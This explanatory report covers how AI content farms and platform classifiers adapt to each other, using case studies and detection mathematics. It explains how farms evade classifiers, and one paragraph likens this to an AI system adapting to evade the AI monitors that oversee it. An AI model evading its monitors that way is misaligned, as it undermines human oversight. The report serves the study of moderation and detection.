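# Generative content farms and platform classifiers: how each adapts to the other

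## What are generative content farms, and what do platforms use against them?

A content farm is an organisation that publishes large volumes of cheap material to draw clicks, and usually earns money from the ads beside it. Older farms hired freelance writers to cover topics people were already searching for online. A generative content farm uses generative AI to mass-produce posts, videos, songs or web pages for money or reach. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok respond with human reviewers, software that sorts uploads, changes to what they recommend and rules about whom they pay. When the farms change their output in response, the platforms update their defences.

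The podcast company Inception Point AI shows how low production costs can make small audiences profitable. It releases 3,000 episodes a week at a cost of about $1 each, according to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025), under the names of some 50 invented hosts. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* reports a content staff of four and estimates that, with automatically placed advertisements, a show can turn a profit from as few as 20 listeners. At that rate, roughly five cents a listener, an episode that cost $100 to write and record would need 2,000 listeners to break even, more than a show on a niche subject such as knitting might ever attract.

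Anyone could always post the same video a thousand times, but platforms can match copies. For some kinds of illegal material, they compare uploads against a list of hashes (short fingerprints of known files). Making a thousand *different* videos used to cost money, but generative AI has brought the cost of each additional distinct item close to zero. According to *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), a vast range of niche material would find some viewers, but most of it would attract too few to repay a human maker. When production costs almost nothing, even a tiny audience is enough to cover it.

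Some farms are run for influence rather than money. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, links 358 AI-written websites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers. NewsGuard counts a website as an AI content farm if AI produced a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. In this report, the term also covers videos, songs and social media posts, as well as operations that disclose their use of AI.

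### AI-generated, low-quality and forbidden

The output of these farms is commonly called AI slop. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually made in bulk with AI (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. Kommers and colleagues doubt that slop has a sharp boundary and instead list its typical features: it seems competent on the surface but has little substance, it takes far less effort than the same work would without AI, and it is suited to mass production. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) uses 516 Reddit posts and comments to develop a definition that includes the audience's objections and the platforms' part in spreading the material. A video that nobody minds could count as slop for Kommers and colleagues but not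 for Li and Banks, so an estimate of "the share of slop" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

A post can be AI-generated, be bad, or break a platform's rules, and each of these can be true without the others. A carefully edited lecture with a synthetic voice is AI-generated but may be neither bad nor against the rules. A fraudulent advertisement typed by hand breaks the rules without any help from AI. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers can take human-written text for slop, and that plenty of AI-generated text does not read as slop.

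Most platforms do not ban content simply for being AI-generated. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-five explicitly applied their existing rules, such as those on impersonation or fraud, to AI-generated posts. Only five restricted AI content that was otherwise acceptable. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated answers, and Yelp banned AI-generated reviews of businesses. Platforms also defined AI-generated content differently. TikTok included any image, video or audio that machine learning had generated or modified, while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, counted only works made entirely or mostly by AI.

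Some platforms have become stricter since then, but platforms mostly still allow AI-generated content. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reported in August that YouTube still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules. So YouTube could not decide what to do with a video just from knowing exactly how it was made.

### One video's route through a platform

Li and Banks open their paper with a one-minute AI-generated melodrama, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring but loses his partner to a rich white cat. If a farm uploaded a similar video to YouTube, it would join more than 20 million others uploaded that day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026).

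The platform first runs automated checks on the video, mainly using classifiers, which are models that assign a piece of content, an account or a group of accounts to a category such as "violates" or "allowed". A classifier typically produces a score, and the platform decides what to do at each score level. YouTube acts without a human only when its systems are highly confident of a violation. In most cases, they just flag the video for a reviewer. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, explain that running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to keep such models for the ambiguous cases that smaller ones handle badly.

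Platforms also run separate checks for signs of AI origin. Gao and colleagues found nine platforms that look for digital signatures, such as the watermarks and metadata that many AI tools attach to their output, and five that also run classifiers to detect AI material without them. Platforms usually label the video and leave it up. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic synthetic footage but exempted anything clearly unrealistic or animated, so the cat melodrama would probably have needed no disclosure.

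If a classifier flags the video, a human reviewer decides whether to remove it, restrict it to adults or leave it up. A removal can also contribute to the farm losing its whole channel. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, YouTube removes a channel that collects three strikes in 90 days.

A video that survives still needs viewers. The platform's recommender selects which items each user sees, usually by predicting engagement, meaning how likely the user is to watch, like, share or comment. Platforms can demote a video in the recommender so that it stays online but few people see it. Medium, a publishing site, keeps fully AI-generated articles out of its algorithmic promotion, and Snapchat has announced that it will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*). By contrast, Li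 and Banks cite Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, as saying that Facebook treats AI-generated posts like human ones, so a like or a share brings the user more of them.

YouTube decides separately whether a channel can earn advertising income, and it judges the channel as a whole. Reviewers look at a selection of the channel's videos, such as the newest and the most viewed, and can refuse it that income if it seems to make its videos from a template, even though every video may stay up.

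Any logged-in viewer can report a YouTube video at any point, and a report leads to human review. Many platforms also have a "not interested" button meant to influence recommendations, though Li and Banks cite research in which such signals often seemed to have little effect.

Uploaders can appeal. YouTube says in *Our Policies* that it offers appeals because it sometimes makes mistakes. A person reviews the case and, according to Google's *Appeals*, upholds or reverses the decision. AI labels are harder to contest. Gao and colleagues found 13 platforms that applied them automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way for creators to object when their human-made work was mislabelled.

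YouTube trains its automated systems on past human reviews, so a decision about a cat melodrama can affect its classifier even after the video is gone. Kath and colleagues describe abuse detection as a cycle in which a platform gathers labelled examples, detects violations, handles reviews and appeals, and audits the results, which shape the next round. Gathering labels has long been the slow part because human moderators cannot produce them as fast as new forms of abuse appear. Language models can now speed this up by labelling posts or inventing examples of a new threat, but they may add their own biases to the training data.

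### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Three ratios describe how well a classifier works. As an example, an imaginary platform receives 100,000 videos in a day, and 2,000 of them break a rule.

| | Breaks a rule | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 97,020 | 97,420 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 1,600 out of 2,580, or 62%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags, here 980 out of 98,000, or 1%.

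Even with a false positive rate of 1%, 38% of the flags in the table are wrong because legitimate videos outnumber violations by 49 to 1. If violations were ten times rarer, with the same recall and false positive rate, the classifier would flag 160 violations and 998 legitimate videos, and precision would drop to about 14%. With 20 million uploads a day and the proportions in the table, it would wrongly flag 196,000 legitimate videos daily. Such errors can affect people's livelihoods. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from human YouTubers who never appear on camera that the campaign against slop was penalising them too.

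The platform can shift these numbers by changing the score at which it flags a video. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more videos that break no rules. YouTube in effect uses a high threshold for automatic action, where a mistake directly affects the creator, and a lower one for human review, where a mistake mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Reviewers can check the flagged videos and count the errors, but the 400 missed violations are mixed in with 97,020 legitimate videos, and the platform can estimate their number only by reviewing a sample of what the classifier let through. A farm that gets past the classifier therefore barely shows up in the platform's routine figures.

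### What each side is trying to achieve

A commercial farm maximises income minus cost. In a simple form,

$$\text{profit} = N\,(s \cdot v \cdot m - c) - F,$$

where N is the number of items it posts, s the share that stay up, v the average number of views for each of those, m the income per view, c the cost of making and posting one item, and F the fixed costs, such as staff and software. (For a propaganda operation, m would stand for whatever a view is worth to its sponsor.) When c is close to zero, the farm can profit even if most of its items fail, and as long as the average item earns more than c, it pays to post another.

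Most of the platform's tools act on one term of this formula. Classifiers and reviewers lower s, demotion lowers v, and payment rules lower m. So the farm has to adapt to both the recommender, which spreads videos with high predicted engagement, and the classifier, which stops videos with high violation scores. These demands can conflict, because shock and distress may hold viewers but can also bring a video closer to breaking the rules on violence or deception. The most profitable video is often just inside the rules.

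The platform's objective is harder to write down because its parts have no common unit. The platform wants less abuse, fewer wrongful removals, users who stay and watch, and lower spending on computing and reviewers. In the table, the abuse is the 400 missed violations, and the wrongful removals are however many of the 980 wrong flags end in a removal. The platform has to judge how many missed violations are as bad as one wrongful removal, and the answer will differ between fraud and a dull slideshow. YouTube says its staff make such judgements by watching dozens or even hundreds of videos before a policy change, to see which ones each possible rule would remove.

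Platforms are only partly opponents of content farms, because they profit from some of the same views. A cat melodrama with 186.5 million views annoys some users, but the platform can show advertising to its audience. Some platforms also help users generate content. Of the 40 that Gao and colleagues examined, 17 offered their own AI tools, mostly for making creative material.

Content farms and platforms can both now use generative AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 specialists in trust and safety, the field that protects users from harmful content and conduct online. The participants broadly expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and defenders to gain much stronger tools later. This was a forecast rather than a measurement, and the participants worked on child safety, elections,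 harassment, scams and violent extremism, where the harm is usually more obvious than with slop.

Whether the prediction comes true for content farms depends on what happens after each side has adapted to the other. Can platforms build defences that still work once the farms adapt, or does every improvement eventually stop working? What can we learn from the decades that email providers and search engines have spent fighting spammers? AI developers increasingly use AI monitors, which check the outputs, reasoning or actions of other AI systems. If the monitored system can adapt as a content farm does, how much of the same pattern should developers expect?

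## How does a content farm adapt to a platform?

The operator of a content farm can adapt it to a platform by tracking which posts succeed, without knowing how the platform works. The operator posts many different items, makes more of whatever drew viewers, drops the rest and replaces accounts that disappear. After enough rounds, the farm's output suits the recommender and gets past the classifier. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through a similar process of selection, in which the ones that happen to survive it multiply.

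The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes an extreme case. A man in Pakistan ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers that posted anti-Muslim AI videos for a British audience. He told the reporters that his English was poor and that he had not looked at what the videos said. "I just knew that I was getting views," he said. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but he could choose what to post next from the view counts alone.

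### The steps of the loop

A content farm starts by posting many versions of an item, changing the topic, opening, narrator or language, because each extra version costs almost nothing. Few operators write from scratch. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how Harry Chang, who makes AI videos that sell supplements, copied a script from another account, changed the story around it and used AI-generated presenters. His version got 1.3 million views on TikTok. A job advertisement linked to the same supplement brand listed a requirement of ten AI videos a day based on "proven formulas".

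The operator then publishes the variants, often across many accounts, which allows more attempts and reduces the damage from losing any one account. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 smartphones at Doublespeed, a start-up that runs AI-generated accounts to promote products. Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated "Influencers" on Instagram* reports that the hacker also shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts that the company operated.

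Next, the operator checks the results, copies what worked and drops what failed. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares mass posting to guessing a PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. The comparison conveys the volume but omits the learning, since a wrong PIN gives no hint of the right one, but an operator who sees a video get 50,000 views has some idea of what to try next.

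An operator who loses an account can upload the same material to a new one. Some operators may buy an established account instead of building a new audience. In August 2025, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported on a Brazilian marketplace for TikTok accounts that already earned money.

A farm can adapt to a classifier that its operator has never heard of. Suppose a platform's classifier catches videos with one synthetic voice more often than videos with another. Videos with the second voice will stay up longer and collect more views. An operator who copies the most viewed videos will gradually switch to that voice, perhaps without noticing the removals.

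### Following 354 accounts on TikTok

The most detailed study of such accounts is *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), from AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms. In it, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues examined what they call agentic AI accounts, which use generative AI to automate production and quickly test what the algorithm and the audience favour.

To find the accounts, the researchers opened a new TikTok account and watched a few dozen AI-generated posts. They then scrolled through its For You feed, TikTok's personalised main page, in three two-hour sessions in July and August 2025. They watched AI posts to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds, so TikTok recommended more and more of them. They found 383 accounts this way. From 13 August to 13 September, they visited 354 of these every day and recorded each account's videos, views and followers.

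The 354 accounts had published 43,798 items over their lifetimes and collected more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 per item. They published 9,898 of those items during the month, an average of just under one a day per account, but 123 accounts posted nothing and one posted 374 times. The record for a single day was 70 posts.

Posting more did not reliably bring more views. None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten most viewed. One of the busiest posted 165 times in the month and averaged only 1,721 views per post, while the most viewed account drew 98 million views that month. Across accounts, the correlation between posting and views was 0.20, so posting volume accounted for only about 4% of the variation in views. Stanusch and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to a few viral videos that outweighed everything else.

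The study offers good evidence of copying. Most of the content in the ten most viewed accounts seemed to come from the same prompt or slight edits of it. When a format went viral, new accounts appeared to exploit it. For example, 22 accounts specialised in AI-generated scenes of young women in crowded metro carriages, some of them sexualised or depicting assault. Some of these accounts later stopped posting. About two thirds of the 354 accounts kept to a single topic, and only 19% tried several. Much of the variety was therefore between accounts rather than within them.

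The evidence that operators *test* their content is weaker. The study's definition of an agentic AI account includes testing, but the researchers selected accounts for posting AI content and never saw an operator compare results. Their method also favoured accounts that TikTok was already recommending. A farm whose videos reached almost nobody would rarely have appeared in the feed, so the sample probably makes farms look more successful than they are.

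During the month, 32 of the 354 accounts (9%) disappeared or changed their names. By 13 November, 68 of the original 383 (18%) were inaccessible. Stanusch and colleagues could not tell how many TikTok had removed and how many their owners had deleted, so the figures are an upper limit on TikTok's removals among these accounts.

The account realscarytok shows several steps of the loop. It posted invented events as news footage, sometimes with the logos of real broadcasters. By mid-September its 1,333 videos had 85 million views, and the account stayed online until 17 October. Its operator also posted through second and third accounts. Another account, which specialised in AI-generated explosions and disasters, vanished, and the same kind of content soon reappeared under a new username.

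The realscarytok profile also linked to Yapper.so, which sells tools for making viral AI videos. The site offers ready-made prompts, access to video generators, and a catalogue of example videos, some with view counts. A beginner can therefore start from formats that worked for someone else, without first posting hundreds of failures. Stanusch and colleagues found 38 accounts whose profiles referred to AI tools or paid courses, so some operators were apparently earning money from teaching others to copy them. Yapper.so's testimonials about rising incomes are advertising and do not show that a typical customer profits.

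### What an operator can learn from the results

Views are usually the quickest signal. Zou and Xu (2026) explain in *After One-Click Video* that a platform first shows a newcomer's video to a small trial audience, perhaps 100 people. If it does better than similar videos, the platform shows it to perhaps 500, and so on. An operator can soon see that a video has stalled, but whether it stalls depends largely on chance. Suppose 35% of people would watch one video to the end and 30% would finish another. With 100 trial viewers each, the weaker video would still do better about one time in five.

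The signal becomes noisier as farms upload more, because users spend limited time on untested videos. If uploads grew tenfold and total trial viewing stayed the same, each video would have just ten trial viewers, and comparing the two videos would be little better than guessing. This makes it harder for a farm to learn, but gives a mediocre video a better chance of getting through by luck. Zou and Xu simulated this with invented parameters, in which 5% of new videos were good. At the original volume, nearly all the videos that reached the largest audience were good. With ten times as many uploads and no more good videos than before, that share fell to about 12%.

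Even an accurate view count only partly measures what viewers think of a video. Zou and Xu argue that trial viewing mostly measures a video's cover and first three seconds, so an operator who follows it will learn to improve openings rather than whole videos. Comments are also hard to interpret. Stanusch and colleagues point out that people who denounce a video as slop add to its engagement, which can spread it further.

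Loss of reach is harder to interpret. When views fall, the platform may have demoted the account, viewers may have tired of the format, or the last few videos may have done poorly by chance. Stanusch and colleagues describe two accounts whose engagement dropped steeply after they began to promote health supplements. Even with months of posts, the researchers could not tell whether TikTok had limited the accounts' reach or viewers had lost interest.

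A refusal of payment comes later, since an account usually needs an audience before it can apply. It also reveals little about any particular video if the platform, like YouTube, judges the channel as a whole. Human creators struggle with this too. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) reports that YouTubers who found the platform's rules opaque altered reused footage in ways they believed might affect automated detection. An operator who changes several things at once and then gets paid can't tell which change mattered, or whether a different reviewer took a different view.

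Removal is the clearest sign that the platform objects to something, but it can take months. The realscarytok account drew 85 million views before it disappeared. An operator also learns less from losing a whole account than from losing one video, because any of the account's videos could have contributed, and realscarytok had 1,333. Since views arrive much sooner than removals, a farm will tend to learn what the recommender favours well before it learns what the classifier catches.

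### How many posts does it take?

A farm can do well despite such poor information if it posts enough. In the TikTok study, about 9% of accounts disappeared or changed their names in a month. If that rate held, an average account would last about 11 months, long enough for about 330 posts at one a day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one post in 500 becomes a hit and that each post's success is independent of the others. The chance of at least one hit is

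$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{330}\approx 48\%.$$

An operator with one account is roughly as likely to get no hits as to get at least one. With 20 such accounts, the operator publishes 6,600 posts and can expect about 13 hits, and the chance of getting none is less than two in a million. The operator's results become much more predictable even though the individual posts are no better.

Copying successful formats can then raise the hit rate. Suppose the 6,600 posts are split evenly among 20 formats, with 330 posts in each. Nineteen formats still average one hit per 500 posts, but the other averages one per 100. The whole batch now yields about 16 hits on average. The better format has a 64% chance of getting three or more hits, but there is a 43% chance that at least one ordinary format does so by luck. An operator who copies any format with three or more hits will therefore often copy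 an ordinary one.

Copying the wrong format does little harm, however, because it still produces the usual one hit in 500. Suppose the operator divides the next 6,600 posts equally among the formats that had three or more hits, or among all 20 if none did. On average, about half of the new posts will go to the better format, and the expected number of hits will rise from 16 to about 40, without the operator needing to know why that format works.

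This calculation leaves out a risk that real farms face. If all 20 accounts use similar material, one change to the recommender or classifier can hurt them all at once. Adding accounts protects an operator against bad luck with individual videos, but much less against such a change.

### A network of YouTube news channels

*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, a March 2026 investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks more closely at a single network of 26 channels in English and Russian. The channels mixed real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of a Ukrainian port. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and at least one channel had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions.

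The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, and one channel accounted for over a billion of them. Some channels were several years old, the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone turned them into content farms in 2025. The total may therefore include views from before the change.

There is strong evidence that at least some of the channels worked together. Different channels published nearly identical videos, and some videos on one channel carried another's branding. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. This suggests shared control or a shared supplier, but it does not show whether anyone was learning from the results.

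The channels' changes of topic come closer to showing adaptation to the platform. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan, then moved together to the war in Ukraine. Some later turned to unrest in Iran and its tensions with the United States. DFRLab says this pattern is consistent with testing which subjects draw the most engagement, but it is also consistent with following the news. DFRLab does not show whether channels dropped subjects after views fell and expanded those whose views rose, which would be stronger evidence of testing.

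Some channels became unavailable while DFRLab was investigating, and others with the same marks of AI production appeared. An operator replacing lost channels would produce this pattern, but so would a network that was growing anyway. Of the 26 channels, 23 were still active on 23 March 2026. This shows that the network could last, but it isn't in itself evidence of adaptation, because channels that YouTube leaves alone have little to adapt to.

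### New accounts change more than old ones

A Chinese network provides better evidence of change over time. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,985 accounts on three platforms that published promotional articles for AI assistants to find and cite. The study focuses on who published the articles rather than whether AI wrote them, but like a generative content farm, such a network has to keep producing whatever a platform's systems will pick up.

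On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, product rankings and buying recommendations rose from 16% of the network's promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. Among 211 accounts active in both years, however, the median share of such articles rose only from 7% to 10%. Accounts that joined in 2025 published half of that year's promotional articles, and 79% of theirs were product rankings or buying recommendations. More than half of these new accounts published no promotional articles in the last 60 days of the study.

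A farm can adapt by moving new ideas to new accounts, even if its individual accounts do not change. The TikTok accounts fit this pattern, since 65% of them dated from 2025 and most kept to one topic. Anyone who followed only older accounts could wrongly conclude that the farm had stopped adapting.

Removals can also change which behaviour survives, even when no operator plans it. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated accounts on X that used crude automation rather than convincing generative AI. X had suspended 97% of them. The suspended accounts were newer than the survivors and posted on more rigid schedules. They were also shorter-lived, but that is weak evidence of a difference in behaviour because suspension itself ends an account's life. The difference in schedules suggests that X's enforcement left behind accounts that looked less mechanical.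 An operator who copied the survivors would copy that trait too.

Operators sometimes react faster than this. In March 2026, a national television programme in China exposed the practice of planting articles for AI assistants, using ranked lists as its example. Articles with ranking titles fell from 50% of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign kept its rankings through the summer, but in the first days of September, 71 of its 80 articles took other forms. Many of the new articles claimed to correct misleading rankings before presenting the brand's "real" standing. This time the existing accounts did change what they posted. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

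The change was so sudden that it looks more like an instruction from the operator than the gradual spread of methods that worked. It coincided with a Chinese regulator's bulletin about this kind of marketing, but Tang and colleagues caution that they cannot link the two, and that the network's clients may have begun to order a different kind of article.

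## How can a platform catch farms whose posts are all different?

A platform can block exact copies of a video it has removed, but a generative content farm rarely posts them. Judging each post separately is also getting harder as AI output becomes more like human work. But most farms have to post a lot to make money, which gives the platform many samples of their output and a long record of how their accounts behave.

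### How much can one post reveal?

Imagine a complete list of possible posts, showing how often people write each one and how often an AI model does. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far these two sets of frequencies differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |H(x)-M(x)|,$$

where H(x) is the probability that a human post is x, and M(x) is the probability that an AI-generated post is x. TV is 0 if both sources produce every post equally often, and 1 if no post could come from both.

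*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI posts limits how accurate any detector can be. If half of all posts are AI-generated, even the best possible detector will misjudge ½(1 − TV) of them. At a TV of 0.1, it will be wrong 45% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A better algorithm can't reduce this error, because many posts could have come from either source and don't contain the information needed to tell which.

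Researchers often measure detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

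At any threshold, a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and recall cannot exceed 1. Averaging the highest possible recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives the formula. A TV of 0.1 caps the AUROC at 0.595.

For a platform, the limit on recall matters more than the average. If the TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of AI posts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

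Nobody knows the real TV between human and AI posts, because there are too many possible posts to count. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models. They sorted words and word fragments into five groups, then compared sequences of those groups. Larger models produced text closer to human web text. This supports the prediction that better models will be harder to detect, but it is weak evidence of how close today's models have come. The grouping also discards most of the wording, which can only make the two sources look more alike than they are.

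TV also depends on whose writing the detector must distinguish from AI output. Schnell contrasts two studies of student essays. In one, seven general-purpose detectors from 2023 wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, apparently because the wording was predictable. In the other, detectors built for a single standardised exam separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. A large platform hosts writing in many languages and genres, so its problem is closer to the one in the first study.

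### Many posts from one source

A platform can look at all of an account's posts together. Suppose it has n posts that are independent of each other and all come from the same source, either human or AI. An inequality in *Cutoffs for product chains* (2017), a paper on probability theory, gives a minimum for the TV of the whole collection:

$$\mathrm{TV}_n\ge 1-(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}.$$

If each post has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, then 500 posts have a combined TV of at least 0.92. The best possible detector would misjudge at most 4% of such collections, compared with 45% of single posts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) used a similar argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to answer Sadasivan and colleagues. Their example was a suspected Twitter bot, whose posts anyone can collect in large numbers.

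The evidence builds up faster for some differences between AI and human posts than for others. Suppose 10% of AI posts contain a giveaway that never appears in human posts, such as a chatbot's leftover suggestions for further edits. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is 0.1, and 20 AI posts have an 88% chance of including at least one giveaway. Suppose instead that a certain phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones. The TV for a single post is still 0.1, but after 20 posts the best detector would be wrong about a third of the time. With 500 posts, its error rate would fall to about 1%.

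Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that this uncertainty is unavoidable if we know only each item's total variation distance. A farm operator who checks posts for obvious giveaways can therefore delay detection considerably, even if the posts remain slightly unusual in other ways.

As AI models improve and the TV falls, the platform needs more posts to catch a farm. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number. To guarantee the same combined TV of 0.92, the formula requires about 2,000 posts at a TV of 0.05 and about 12,600 at a TV of 0.02. An account that posts once a day for 11 months produces only about 330, so a farm that spreads 6,600 posts over 20 accounts gives the platform little evidence about each one. If the platform discovers that the accounts belong together, it can use all 6,600.

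### Posts that share a template

Real farms break the assumption that posts are independent, as the reused prompts in the TikTok study suggest. If a farm publishes 500 identical posts, they provide no more evidence of their origin than one post does. If it makes 50 variants from each of ten templates, they provide as much evidence as between 10 and 500 independent posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to related posts and found that the number of posts needed for detection rises with the size of each related group and how strongly the posts within it are related.

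But templates also give the platform good evidence that videos have a common source, especially when fifty videos with nearly the same plot appear on 20 supposedly unrelated accounts. The similarity may reveal little about whether AI made the videos, and it doesn't prove a common source, because people copy successful formats and buy the same ready-made prompts. To find out whether one operator runs the accounts, the platform needs to know more about the accounts themselves.

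The calculation also assumes that each account is entirely human or entirely AI. If a person writes half of an account's posts, the TV between its average post and human writing is halved, so the platform needs four times as many posts.

### A detector tested on real bots

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested how much combining an account's messages helps detection. To train their detectors, they imitated what a bot operator might do. They took 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users, in 17 languages, and had two language models write what each user might have posted at the same point in the conversation. The models were given a short description of the user, based on earlier messages, and in half of the set-ups they were also given similar conversations the user had taken part in.

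The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.97 on single messages of this kind that it had not seen in training. None of the researchers' detectors did better than 0.72 on Fox8-23, a collection of posts by real AI-powered bots on Twitter. But averaging the scores of each account's messages raised the best AUROC to 0.989, or about 0.97 with just 20 messages per account.

This is strong evidence that judging accounts works better than judging messages. It also shows that related messages provide less information than independent ones. If the scores had been independent and normally distributed, averaging 20 of them would have raised an AUROC of 0.72 to more than 0.99.

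The Twitter bots were also fairly easy targets. By Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, an AUROC of 0.72 is possible only if the TV is at least 0.25. The bots in Fox8-23 had revealed themselves in their posts and used older AI models. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may do much worse against today's more advanced bots. In their own data, messages were harder to detect if they came from the larger language model or if the model had seen the user's past conversations.

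A platform cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.989 how many accounts a detector would catch at a false positive rate low enough to accept. The researchers say that no platform should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, because the detectors can mistake real people for bots.

### Google's Scalable Cluster Termination System

Google researchers have designed a system that first looks for account clusters, which are groups of accounts that one operator or script probably runs, and then judges what they post. Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe the system, called the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*.

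The system starts with an account-relatedness detector, which groups accounts that look connected. It compares technical traces and patterns of behaviour, such as when accounts upload and how they use the platform's programming interface. The researchers keep most of these signals secret. None of them depends on the videos looking alike, so an operator can't escape the detector just by generating more varied videos.

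A synthetic-content classifier then scores the accounts' text, images and sound for signs of mass production with AI. The system treats a cluster as suspicious only if the accounts seem related and their content shows similar signs of AI production. This is meant to protect a lone artist who experiments with AI and a group of related channels that post ordinary videos.

A large language model improves the classifier in two stages. The first stage writes a short summary of a channel's videos, based on their frames, sound, transcripts, titles and descriptions, and on the pace of uploads. It looks mainly for repetitive stories and posting too regular for a human, rather than for flaws in individual pixels. In the second stage, a language model classifies the channel as a whole from the summaries, which give it much less material to process than raw video would.

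The researchers use two techniques to help the classifier keep up with new kinds of slop. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's existing weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For instance, instead of retraining a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, engineers might train two grids of 4,096 by 8, which together contain 0.4% as many weights. Automatic prompt optimisation searches for more effective written instructions for the model, so it can change what the classifier looks for without retraining.

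Both techniques should need fewer labelled examples than training a new classifier. But Mathur and colleagues had too few examples from newer video generators, such as Sora and Kling, to measure how well the system adapts to them, and they call its ability to adapt a hypothesis.

Finally, the system acts against a channel automatically if its score is above an upper threshold, approves it automatically if the score is below a lower one, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. The language model's decisions expire after a time so that the platform doesn't keep acting on outdated judgements.

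### What the precision and recall figures mean

Mathur and colleagues report the following results for the classifier:

| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Violates | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sex and nudity | Violates | 95% | 68% |
| Sex and nudity | Approve | 88% | 95% |
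| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approve | 72% | 95% |

For sex and nudity, 95% of the automatic decisions against channels were correct, but the system missed 32% of the channels that broke the rules. Human reviewers might still catch some of these. The researchers chose high precision to reduce wrongful removals.

In the "Approve" rows, precision is the share of approved channels that were acceptable. In the shock and gore category, 28% of the automatic approvals were therefore wrong. This is the weakest result in the table, and mistakes in this category could expose children to disturbing videos. The table gives no figures for automatic action against shock and gore channels.

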